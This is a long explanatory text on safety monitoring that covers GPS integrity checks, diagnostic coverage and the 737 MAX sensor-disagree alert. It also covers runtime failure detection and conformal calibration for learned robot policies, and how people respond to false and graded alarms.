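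| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time-to-alert | Permitted integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route over land | 3.7 km | none | 5 minutes | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Terminal area around an airport | 1.85 km | none | 15 seconds | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | none | 10 seconds | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type I | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
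| Approach with vertical guidance, type II | 40 m | 20 m | 6 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 6 seconds | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach |

In a Category I approach, the pilots follow their instruments down to about 60 metres above the runway threshold and then land by sight. The vertical limit ranges from 10 to 35 metres because ICAO derived the two ends differently. The 10-metre figure matches the monitors of the older radio-beam landing system, and the 35-metre figure comes from an analysis of how large a constant error could be before the aircraft came too close to obstacles. An aircraft that clears the obstacles may still land badly, and ICAO warns that a vertical error above 15 metres can significantly reduce the safety margin. Designers who use a limit above 10 metres therefore have to analyse the errors further. One accepted method is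 to show that, when something has failed, the probability of an error above 15 metres is below 10⁻⁵.

The receiver can't compare its error with the alert limit because the aircraft's true position is unknown, so it calculates a protection level instead. *GPS Easy Suite II* (Borre, 2009) defines the horizontal protection level as the radius of a circle, centred on the true position, that is assured to contain the indicated position for chosen probabilities of a false alarm and a missed detection. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the pilots should not use the system for that approach, even if every satellite is working.

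### A receiver consistency check with numbers

A satellite navigation receiver measures its distance to each satellite from the travel time of a radio signal. It needs four satellites because it has four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. A fifth satellite provides an extra measurement, which the receiver can use to check whether the others are consistent. Receivers have used this method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), since about 1990.

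The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose one satellite is directly overhead and four others are due north, east, south and west, each 37 degrees above the horizon. From each measured distance the receiver subtracts the distance it expects at an approximate position, which leaves a small remainder. It then calculates

*D = (north + south) − (east + west)*

If the aircraft is farther north than the receiver assumed, the north remainder falls and the south remainder rises by the same amount. If it is higher, all four remainders fall equally. A clock error also shifts all four equally. None of these changes affects D, so D should be zero wherever the aircraft is, apart from measurement errors.

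Suppose each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The four errors combine to give D a standard deviation of 8 metres. If the designer accepts one false alarm in 100,000 checks, the threshold is 4.42 standard deviations, or 35 metres.

Now a fault on the north satellite adds 50 metres to its measured distance. With the random errors included, the remainders are +52 metres for north, −4 for east, +3 for south and +1 for west:

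*D = (52 + 3) − (−4 + 1) = 58 metres*

This exceeds 35, so the receiver issues an alert. In this geometry, each metre of error in the north measurement moves the calculated position by 0.625 metres, so the position is now about 31 metres too far south. The alert comes before the position error reaches the 40-metre limit.

Borre's general method fits a position to all the measurements by least squares, sums the squared residuals, and compares the sum with a threshold from the chi-square distribution. With five satellites and equal measurement errors, this is the same test. Here the sum, in units of the measurement variance, is (58 ÷ 8)² = 52.6, which exceeds the threshold of 19.5.

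The designer finds the protection level by working out how large a fault could go unnoticed. Suppose one missed detection in 1,000 faults is acceptable. Random errors can then lower D by 25 metres, so a fault must reach 35 + 25 = 60 metres before the check is almost certain to catch it. A 60-metre fault moves the position by 37.5 metres, which is the horizontal protection level and is just inside the alert limit. If the same four satellites were 53 degrees above the horizon, each metre of range error would move the position by 0.83 metres and the protection level would be 50 metres. That exceeds the alert limit, so the receiver could not support the approach even though nothing had failed.

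The overhead satellite does not appear in D. A 50-metre error in its measurement would shift the calculated height by 125 metres but leave D unchanged, so this arrangement offers no vertical protection. Borre points out that poor geometry makes errors harder to detect but does not mean that there are any.

The check also can't show which satellite is at fault, because an error of −58 metres in the east measurement would have given the same D. According to the National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995), a receiver with five satellites may detect a large error without identifying its source, but with six or more it may be able to identify the faulty satellite. The fifth satellite plays the same role as a second speed-sensor channel, and the sixth plays the same role as a third.

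Satellite orbits are predictable, so a receiver can predict when its integrity check will be unavailable. According to NBAA's *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitor (RAIM)*, guidance from an American business aviation association, the receiver should give the pilot this prediction for the present position and for any chosen future time and place. The pilot can then plan a different approach before taking off.

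### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that a monitor catches. The rate of silent failures is then

*undetected failure rate = failure rate × (1 − coverage)*

If a part fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours, and its monitor has 99% coverage, the rate of undetected failures is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per hour. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, the part would fail 3,000 times a year, and 30 of those failures would go undetected. Raising the coverage to 99.9% would reduce the undetected failures to 3 a year, as would making the part ten times more reliable.

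ICAO's figures for GPS leave a similar gap. The standard allows a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour that a satellite's range error will exceed 4.42 times its broadcast accuracy bound without an alert within 10 seconds, but the total permitted risk for en-route navigation is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The comparison is rough, because many of those range errors are far too small to put an aircraft 3.7 kilometres off course. ICAO's approach guidance makes the same calculation explicitly, combining the probability of a fault with the probability that the monitor detects it. It notes that a single fault is typically likely enough to make a monitor necessary.

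A coverage figure depends on which faults the designers listed. A monitor that catches 99 of 100 listed faults has 99% coverage, even if it misses faults they didn't list. The monitor must also catch each fault early enough for the car or the driver to act. The figure normally refers to parts that break, so it leaves out errors that learned software makes when no part has broken.

Very low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate. Blanch, Walter and Liu (2026), in *Testing Continuity and Integrity for Advanced RAIM and Similar Systems*, consider a requirement that the position error exceed the protection level without an alert at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Testing this directly would take more than 300 million simulated hours. They propose making the simulated faults about 800 times more frequent, which reduces the number of one-hour trials to about 380,000. This reduction depends on their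 assumption that the risk is negligible when no fault is present.

### What defeats a monitor

Redundancy works only if the channels fail independently. If two independent channels each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance of both failing within the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if one failure in fifty has a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, the rate of double failures is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 2,000 times higher. Adding a third channel on the same power supply would hardly help. Voting can even make matters worse, because two sensors with the same error will outvote a correct one.

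ICAO warns that rare disturbances in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, can delay satellite navigation signals over a whole region. An entire constellation can also fail at once. The advanced form of RAIM that Blanch and colleagues describe will combine up to four constellations, from the United States, Europe, China and Russia, and its draft tests include faults that affect a whole constellation. Deliberate interference can be worse, because if someone broadcasts false signals that all fit the same wrong position, D stays at zero. According to Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact*, jamming and such "spoofing" have become a significant concern over the last decade, and detecting them in real time is an active area of research.

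The best defence against shared causes of failure is to use channels that work on different principles. Glare from a low sun could disable two identical cameras, but snow on the road would not have disabled both the magnetic and the optical system of Raytheon's imagined highway car.

Monitors can fail too, and a failed monitor usually looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. If the monitor in the coverage example also fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and nobody tests it during a car's 5,000 hours of use, it will be out of action for an average of 2.5% of that time. This raises the rate of undetected failures from 1 × 10⁻⁷ to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Testing the monitor every time the car starts removes nearly all of this increase.

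Finally, a monitor may detect a fault without alerting anyone. If one of a car's three speed sensors fails, the car can ignore it and rely on the two that still agree, and the owner may never notice. With only two sensors left, the car could not tell which one to trust if another failed, so it has to report the first failure even though it can handle that one without help. ICAO's guidance for ground stations gives a stricter example, in which the station shuts down automatically if a processor fault removes its redundancy.

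### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people on board. The fullest account of the monitoring failures is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff and based partly on Boeing's internal records.

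The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A flight-control function called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically, used data from only one sensor and did not compare it with data from the other. In both accidents, the sensor it used gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

A separate alert was supposed to light up on the pilots' display when the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing had made the alert a standard feature, but it was inoperative on more than 80% of the aircraft, about 200 of them by the time of the first crash.

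A software repair had disabled the Boeing 737 MAX alert that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. In May 2015 Boeing reported to its supplier, Collins, that the alert could appear when one sensor was supplying no valid data, which made the comparison meaningless. Collins changed the software so that the alert would appear only if the display also showed an angle-of-attack dial, an optional extra that most airlines had not bought. Boeing's staff confirmed by testing that the original problem was fixed and accepted the change. Nobody seems to have tested whether the alert still worked on an aircraft without the dial.

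Boeing discovered the defect in August 2017. An internal review concluded that it did not affect safety, and the company postponed the repair until 2020. One employee wrote that pilots should get a bulletin "to let them know what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and did not tell airlines or the American regulator, the FAA, about the defect until after the first crash. In August 2018, two months before the Lion Air crash, Boeing gave that airline a manual that described the alert as working. Pilots who trusted the manual would have taken the absence of an alert to mean that the sensors agreed. A GPS receiver that reports when its own check is unavailable avoids this mistake.

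It is less clear how much a working alert would have changed. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, and Boeing said it was never meant to prompt a specific action by the crew. It also could not have stopped MCAS. But the Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence reduced the crew's awareness of the situation. The House committee also pointed to the aircraft's previous flight, on which the same sensor was already faulty. A working alert could have warned that crew, and then the mechanics, before the aircraft took off again. This seems the stronger argument, since people would have had hours to act on the report instead of seconds.

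The change to MCAS itself was more important. Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported that the FAA would not let the aircraft return to service until MCAS took data from both sensors. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but that isn't necessary if the software can refrain from moving the nose when they disagree.

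## Detecting errors made by learned components

A neural network can give a wrong answer even when no part of the system is faulty, unlike the 737 MAX, whose two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed because one of them was faulty. Instead of writing the network's rules by hand, engineers adjust millions of internal numbers until it gives the right answers on a large set of examples, then rely on it to do as well on new inputs. Suppose a car's network labels a white lorry across the road as a bridge, even though the camera delivered a sharp picture, the computer did every multiplication correctly, and the program reset its watchdog timer on time. A second computer running the same network would make the same mistake, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

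A monitor for a learned component therefore has to look for indirect signs that an answer is unreliable. Much of the recent evidence comes from robot arms, which can fail hundreds of times in a laboratory without hurting anyone. Roboticists call the program that turns camera images into movements a "policy" and each attempt at a task a "run".

### Why the network's own confidence is a poor warning

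An image classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the labels it has learned, so a classifier for cats and dogs has to split it between those two, even for a picture of an aeroplane. High confidence means only that one known label fits much better than the others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the classifier may label the aeroplane a cat with high confidence if the aeroplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

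Low confidence is also misleading. An ordinary photograph of several objects gets a low score because several labels are right. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers on out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs from a different source than the training data. When they set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed on average.

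The confidence of robot policies is hardly more useful. *SAFE* (2025) examines vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. It measures how often a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. For four scores based on the model's confidence, the results ranged from 48% to 56% on familiar tasks and from 54% to 62% on new ones.

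Engineers can also train a policy so that its confidence matches how often it succeeds. *CalVLA* (2026) reports that this separated failures from successes better than several untrained alternatives. But the trained policy completed fewer tasks on average, and it is unclear whether the method beats a simple linear formula applied to the policy's internal values.

### Disagreement, distance, learned predictors and consistency

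Another approach is to train several networks on the same examples from different random starting points and compare their outputs. Training doesn't force the networks to agree on inputs unlike those examples, so disagreement is a warning that the outputs may be wrong.

Disagreement between networks can be harmless in a robot. One network may reach for a cup from the left and another from the right, and both grasps may work. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore sample many possible movements from a single policy and measure whether they fall into a few clear groups, which suggests several good options, or scatter, which suggests that the policy is not producing a clear plan.

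Agreement can also be misleading, because networks trained on more data converge on the same answers and may then agree about unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a related statistical method. Their classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as its training set grew.

A monitor can instead measure how far an input lies from the training data. It usually compares features, the internal values that a network computes from an image. Römer and colleagues use a pair of small networks for this. They fix one network's settings at random values and train the other to copy its output on data from successful runs. The two outputs differ more on unfamiliar inputs, so the monitor uses the size of the difference to score how unfamiliar an input is.

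An unfamiliar situation isn't necessarily dangerous. A general-purpose robot meets new tasks all the time and can do some of them, so *SAFE* argues against treating every unseen situation as a failure. Its method trains a small second network on successful and failed runs of many tasks to predict failures from the policy's features. On simulated tasks not used in training, the predictor ranked a failed run above a successful one 78% of the time, compared with 74% for the best distance measure. It added less than a millisecond to each step.

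This approach requires collecting examples of failure. For its tests on a real robot arm, *SAFE* used 30 failed and 30 successful runs of each of 13 tasks. Collecting failures this way is practical when the failure is a dropped cup, but not when it is a motorway collision.

Checks of consistency over time can be built without examples of failure. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. If the overlapping parts repeatedly conflict, the policy may be failing. A method called STAC samples many plans at each step and measures how much their distribution has shifted since the previous step.

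STAC can be slow. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that generating 256 plans took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the paper's own distance-based score. In nearly all the simulated settings, STAC raised its alarm, on average, later than a successful run would have finished. An alarm that late may still help sort failed runs afterwards, but it doesn't give an operator time to take over.

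Since the methods have different weaknesses, combining them can help. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) pairs two lightweight detectors that need no failure data and finds that they catch complementary kinds of failure.

### Conformal calibration

Each of these methods produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from past cases. In the simplest version, engineers collect *n* successful runs that they did not use to train the monitor, and give each run a single score, the highest value the monitor produced at any time during it. They then sort the scores and choose

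*threshold = the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉*

Here ε is the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept, and the brackets mean rounding up. With *n* = 200 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives 201 × 0.95 = 190.95, which rounds up to 191. The threshold is therefore the 191st score, and nine of the 200 old runs lie above it. The guarantee is

*P(score of a new successful run ≤ threshold) ≥ 1 − ε*

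If the new run and the 200 old ones all come from the same conditions, the new run is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10 ÷ 201, or just under 5%. This argument does not depend on what the score measures or how good it is.

Because the score is the highest value in the run, the 5% covers a false alarm at any point in the run. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses this version with ε = 0.1. STAC adds up its score over the run, so the final value is the highest. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) derives the same kind of guarantee for STAC. Xu and colleagues let the threshold vary during the run because some stages of a task normally produce higher scores than others.

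Small calibration sets limit the method's guarantee. With fewer than 19 runs and ε = 0.05, *k* is larger than *n*, so no past score is high enough to serve as the threshold. The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. With 200 runs, the true rate for a particular set is typically within a few percentage points of 5%, but about one set in a hundred would give a rate above 9%.

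The more serious limitation is the assumption that new cases resemble the old ones. Xu and colleagues calibrated monitors for a robot arm folding a red towel, then tested them with the towel crumpled at the start and a blue spatula beside it. Most of the monitors got worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but someone has to know that the conditions have changed. In simulation, however, the original thresholds still worked well when the camera was moved by 10 centimetres mid-run. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that adding deliberately altered examples to both training and calibration makes detection more robust to such shifts.

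Even when the assumption holds, calibrating on successful runs limits only false alarms. A monitor that outputs random numbers could be calibrated to raise a false alarm in about 5% of successful runs, but it would also catch only about 5% of failures. A low false-alarm rate is therefore not evidence that a monitor catches silent failures. Römer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own guarantee and explain that limiting missed failures would require examples of failure.

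### KnowNo and the robots that followed

Robotics researchers first used conformal calibration with language-model planners to decide when a robot should ask a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KnowNo. In the paper's example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two bowls, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes up to four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each of the options.

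To calibrate the threshold, people mark the correct option in several hundred past situations. Each situation's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct option, and the threshold is computed from these scores with the formula above. In a new situation, the robot scores each option the same way and keeps those that score no higher than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it keeps every option with at least 20% confidence. If the plastic bowl has 55% and the metal bowl 35%, the robot keeps both and asks which one the person means. If only one option remains, the robot acts.

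This guarantee limits errors, not false alarms. The remaining options include the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε, but there is no limit on how often the system can ask for help to achieve this. When Ren and colleagues substituted GPT-3.5, whose answers were biased towards the last options on the list, the system still met its target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. They also tightened ε so that the target success rate would hold for 99 out of 100 possible calibration sets.

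In a test on a real robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, KnowNo completed 74% of 50 trials against a target of 75%. A robot that always took the most confident option completed 38%. But KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of the trials. A person standing next to the robot may accept questions that often, but someone responsible for twenty robots could not.

In another test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses, so it does not rule out failures such as dropping the correct bowl. It also assumes that the description given to the language model includes the relevant objects and that the person answers correctly.

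Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) removed the first of these assumptions in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system samples ten possible movements from the policy, predicts each one's outcome, and has a vision-language model describe the outcomes and compare them with the instruction. "None of the above" is always an option. If only one movement remains after calibration, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control of the arm and correct the movement.

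They compared this with two older arrangements on a task in which the arm put a cup into one of two bins. People intervened in 6% of the time steps with the new system, 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when disagreement among several networks triggered the request. On a harder task, inserting a table leg into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The high figures for disagreement are consistent with the problem of the cup and its two good grasps. The new system depends on accurate predictions, because its guarantee assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would do.

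Other successors try to make requests rarer or more useful. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options remain after calibration, which reduces the number of questions. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains a robot to request help only when an intervention is likely to improve its progress, since a stuck robot may do better by trying again than by calling a person who cannot help. The robot's decision takes into account its performance so far and the operator's apparent skill.

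### Detecting failures while a robot works

KnowNo requests human input before the robot acts, while a failure detector monitors the robot as it moves. Römer and colleagues tested their detector, FIPER, on five tasks. Three were simulated (sorting blocks, stacking blocks, and pushing a T-shaped object into place), and two used real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair to a target position). To provoke failures, they varied conditions such as block size or the rope's starting position.

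FIPER adds up the distance score and the measure of scattered movements separately over a short period, and raises an alarm only when both totals are high. The researchers calibrated it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and averaged the results over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%. The table shows how the results changed with the rule for combining the scores and the type of threshold.

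| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of alarm, as a share of the maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, time-varying threshold without a guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score high, conformal band | 98% | 82% | 8% |

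With the guaranteed band, the detector missed more than a quarter of the failures. Its false-alarm rate of 16% also exceeded the targets, probably because the test included altered conditions that the guarantee does not cover. Performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. FIPER's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 96% for the chair and 66% for sorting blocks with its best overall settings. Xu and colleagues, who also trained without failures, reported about 76% in simulation and 74% on real arms for their best-performing score.

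The last column measures time from the start of the run, so it doesn't show how much warning a person would have had. A bad detector can also score well on this measure. As *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* notes, a monitor that flags every run immediately has an excellent detection time.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, used a stricter measure. They had an AI model mark the moment in each failed run when the mistake became apparent or a human operator would have stepped in, and counted an alarm as early only if it came by that moment. Their detector, VLA-TuG, learns only from the part of a failed run before that moment. They reason that a network trained on pictures of a dropped bowl learns what a failure looks like afterwards, while the useful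 signs come before it.

Each method's score is the share of failures it caught early, averaged over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Guessing would score 20%. On a large simulated benchmark, VLA-TuG scored 68% on familiar tasks and 39% when the task required a skill missing from its training, such as pushing a button. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on a new one. It was still the best of the nine methods in four of the six settings with new tasks.

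Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrated the threshold on failed runs, to limit both false alarms and missed early warnings. They repeated the experiment 14 times with different data. In 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions, depending on the target, the procedure gave no threshold because the detector could not meet both limits. This result is useful because engineers learn before deployment that the monitor is inadequate. Whenever the procedure gave a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of these cases and the early-warning limit in 57% to 90%.

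For comparison, the usual method of calibrating on successful runs met its false-alarm target in 57% to 71% of repetitions on familiar tasks, about what one would expect from a guarantee that holds only on average. On new tasks, it met the target in at most 21% of repetitions.

These results do not show that a person would have time to take over. An alarm in the same step as the failure counts as early, and a step in the large simulated benchmark lasts 0.4 seconds. When the score crossed the threshold, the robot paused and another program corrected the movement. This suits a robot arm at a table, but a car on a motorway cannot simply pause.

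### Confident errors on familiar-looking inputs

Monitors of this kind work best when an error produces observable signs. They can detect a scene that looks unlike the training data, a policy whose plans vary widely or contradict each other, or an arm that misses its grasp and continues as if it were holding the object. In the *SAFE* examples on a real robot, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

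A confident error on a familiar-looking input may produce no detectable sign. A network learns features that help with its task, and nothing in its training leads it to learn others. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The training had not required it to distinguish cats from dogs, so the features of the two overlapped. A standard distance measure ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

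Larger networks reduce this problem slowly. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested had learned from internet-scale data. A detector trained on its features still fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect ranking on a difficult set, even though its training included the unfamiliar images, which no real monitor would have.

Adding a label for "anything else" works only if the training examples for that label resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network is later given. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". It classed bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.

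Their argument is about recognising unfamiliar inputs, which is somewhat different from predicting failures. *SAFE* found that failing runs of different tasks had similar features, so a predictor can recognise some failures even in unfamiliar situations. It still works only if the policy's internal values change when a run is failing.

The lorry that looks like a bridge could pass all these checks. If the network computes nearly the same features for both, the lorry's distance from the training data is small. Other networks trained on the same pictures will probably agree with the first, and the label stays the same from one frame to the next, so the consistency check detects nothing. A learned predictor would catch the error only if its training examples included similar mistakes. Calibrating the threshold does not help if the score stays low. The car is more likely to detect the error with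 a sensor that works on a different principle, such as a laser scanner, which measures a solid surface at bumper height regardless of the camera network's label.

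## Deciding when to raise the alarm

Conformal calibration finds the threshold that meets a given false-alarm rate, but engineers still have to choose the rate. A lower threshold catches more failures and produces more false alarms. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* (2026) gives figures for a hospital alarm that uses a wearable sensor to detect patients getting out of bed. With the threshold at 0.2, the alarm caught 94% of the sensor recordings that showed a bed exit and gave 4.0 false alarms an hour. At 0.7, it caught 87% and gave 0.7 an hour. The better setting depends on how harmful a missed bed exit is compared with a false alarm.

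### The threshold rule

Let *p* be the probability, given the monitor's evidence, that the machine has malfunctioned. C(false) is the cost of an unnecessary alarm, and C(miss) is the extra cost of staying silent about a real failure. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false), and silence has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false)*

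which rearranges to

*p > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss))*

Suppose an unnecessary takeover request costs €10, for the interruption and the small risk in any handover, and a missed failure costs only €990 on average, because most failures end without a crash. The car should then ask the driver to take over whenever the probability of a failure is above 10 ÷ (10 + 990), or 1%.

People don't instinctively weigh the two errors this way. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) ran a game with 207 people who could pay $5 to protect themselves against a possible loss of $20. Needless protection wastes $5 and a missed loss costs $15 more than protecting would have, so paying gives the best average result when the probability of loss exceeds 25%. The players also said how much they would pay for warnings of different quality. When the loss was unlikely, their offers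 fell too little as false alarms became more costly. The researchers think the players didn't distinguish false alarms from misses. A carmaker with the same habit would tolerate too many false alarms in a monitor for rare failures.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one hour in 1,000 contains a real failure. The monitor catches 99% of failures and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal hours, which sounds like a good monitor. In 100,000 hours there are 100 failures, and the monitor catches 99 of them. There are also 99,900 normal hours, which produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

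*99 / (99 + 999) = 9%*

Better detection hardly helps, since a monitor that caught every failure would add only one real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms must drop from 999 to 99, or about one per 1,000 hours. This limit gets stricter as failures get rarer. If a part fails once in 100,000 hours, the monitor can give only about one false alarm in that time.

Under the threshold rule, an alarm with a 9% chance of being real is well worth raising, because 9% is far above the 1% threshold. Safety engineers often reason like this. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in which designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, and most of the alarms are false. But the rule assumes that somebody acts on each alarm, and it ignores how a false alarm affects the response to the next one. On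 the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where a blowout killed 11 workers in 2010, the general safety alarm was off because those responsible "did not want people woke up at 3 a.m. from false alarms", in words quoted by Ugarov and colleagues.

### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true. Most of the rest responded to every alarm or to none.

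Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students play the operator of a chemical plant. About six containers of product passed a checkpoint each minute, and a red light meant that the monitor had classified one as faulty. The student had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass, while also doing subtraction sums. The share of true alarms was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group, and the students knew the figure. In the 70% and 90% groups, students acted on almost every alarm by the second round. In the other three groups, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than nine alarms in ten.

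Those 16 students had good reason to ignore the alarms. They lost the same two points for either error, so the threshold rule gives a cut-off of 50%, and ignoring alarms that were mostly false earned them more money. Drivers may also respond to alarms according to how much each kind of error matters to them. If a driver minds interruptions more than the engineers assumed, the driver's threshold is higher than the car's, and the driver ignores alarms when the probability of a malfunction falls between the two.

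The students behaved very differently when they could check an alarm. In a second experiment, 80 people could spend about eight seconds opening an image that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. They checked most alarms, even when only one in ten was true, and nobody in the 10% and 30% groups ignored nearly all of them. A slower check of about 14 seconds worked nearly as well, although the benefit depended on how many other tasks people had. Checking also left less time for the sums. It is a good remedy for an operator with minutes to spare, but eight seconds would use most of the 11 available in the opening motorway example.

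Frequent false alarms also slow people's responses. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were.

The evidence from driving is more mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with warning systems that gave more false alarms, and others in which compliance stayed about the same. In its own experiment, people ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low.

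The order of true and false alarms also matters. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, put 80 drivers in a simulator and gave each of them two true alerts and one false alert that an emergency vehicle was coming up behind. Drivers whose first alert was false delayed the next real ambulance or police car by 8.45 seconds on average, compared with 1.58 seconds for drivers whose first alert was true. By the third alert, when both groups had had one true and one false, the delays were 3.95 and 3.6 seconds, too close to show a difference between the groups.

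A true alarm can therefore undo much of the harm done by false alarms. A Level 3 car issues a true takeover request at every planned motorway exit, which may help to keep drivers responsive. A separate malfunction warning doesn't have this benefit, because real malfunctions are rare.

Designers can also remove false alarms by fitting the threshold to the situation. In a hospital experiment with two groups of 15, *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* found that adjusting the thresholds to each patient's condition produced fewer alarms, and care providers responded to more of the remaining ones.

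### Alarms that state how likely a failure is

A graded alarm has several levels, such as yellow for a possible failure and red for a probable one. It is meant to let people save their effort for red alarms without losing the information in yellow ones.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this with 44 students and a similar simulated plant. Every system gave 68 alerts in 100 trials.

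| Alarm system | Level | Share of alerts that were true | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Two levels | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three levels | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Three levels | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

The graded alarms reduced unnecessary repairs, but people missed about as many faulty containers as before. In the two-level system, this was because people ignored three-quarters of the 52 yellow warnings. Those 52 warnings included about 15 real faults, slightly more than the 16 red alarms did.

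Student pilots got even less from graded alerts. In the experiments reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. Adding a "maybe" level to the alerts brought no overall benefit. It slowed responses in some of the harder conditions and made the pilots' tracking worse in the first experiment.

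A single-level alarm with a strict threshold may work better than a graded alarm. *Do we really need more stages?* compared graded alarms with single-level alarms set to a loose or a strict threshold. Person and machine together missed the fewest failures with the strict alarm, even though a strict alarm on its own misses more than a loose one. This is probably because people acted on a larger share of the strict alarm's warnings.

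### The case for warning early

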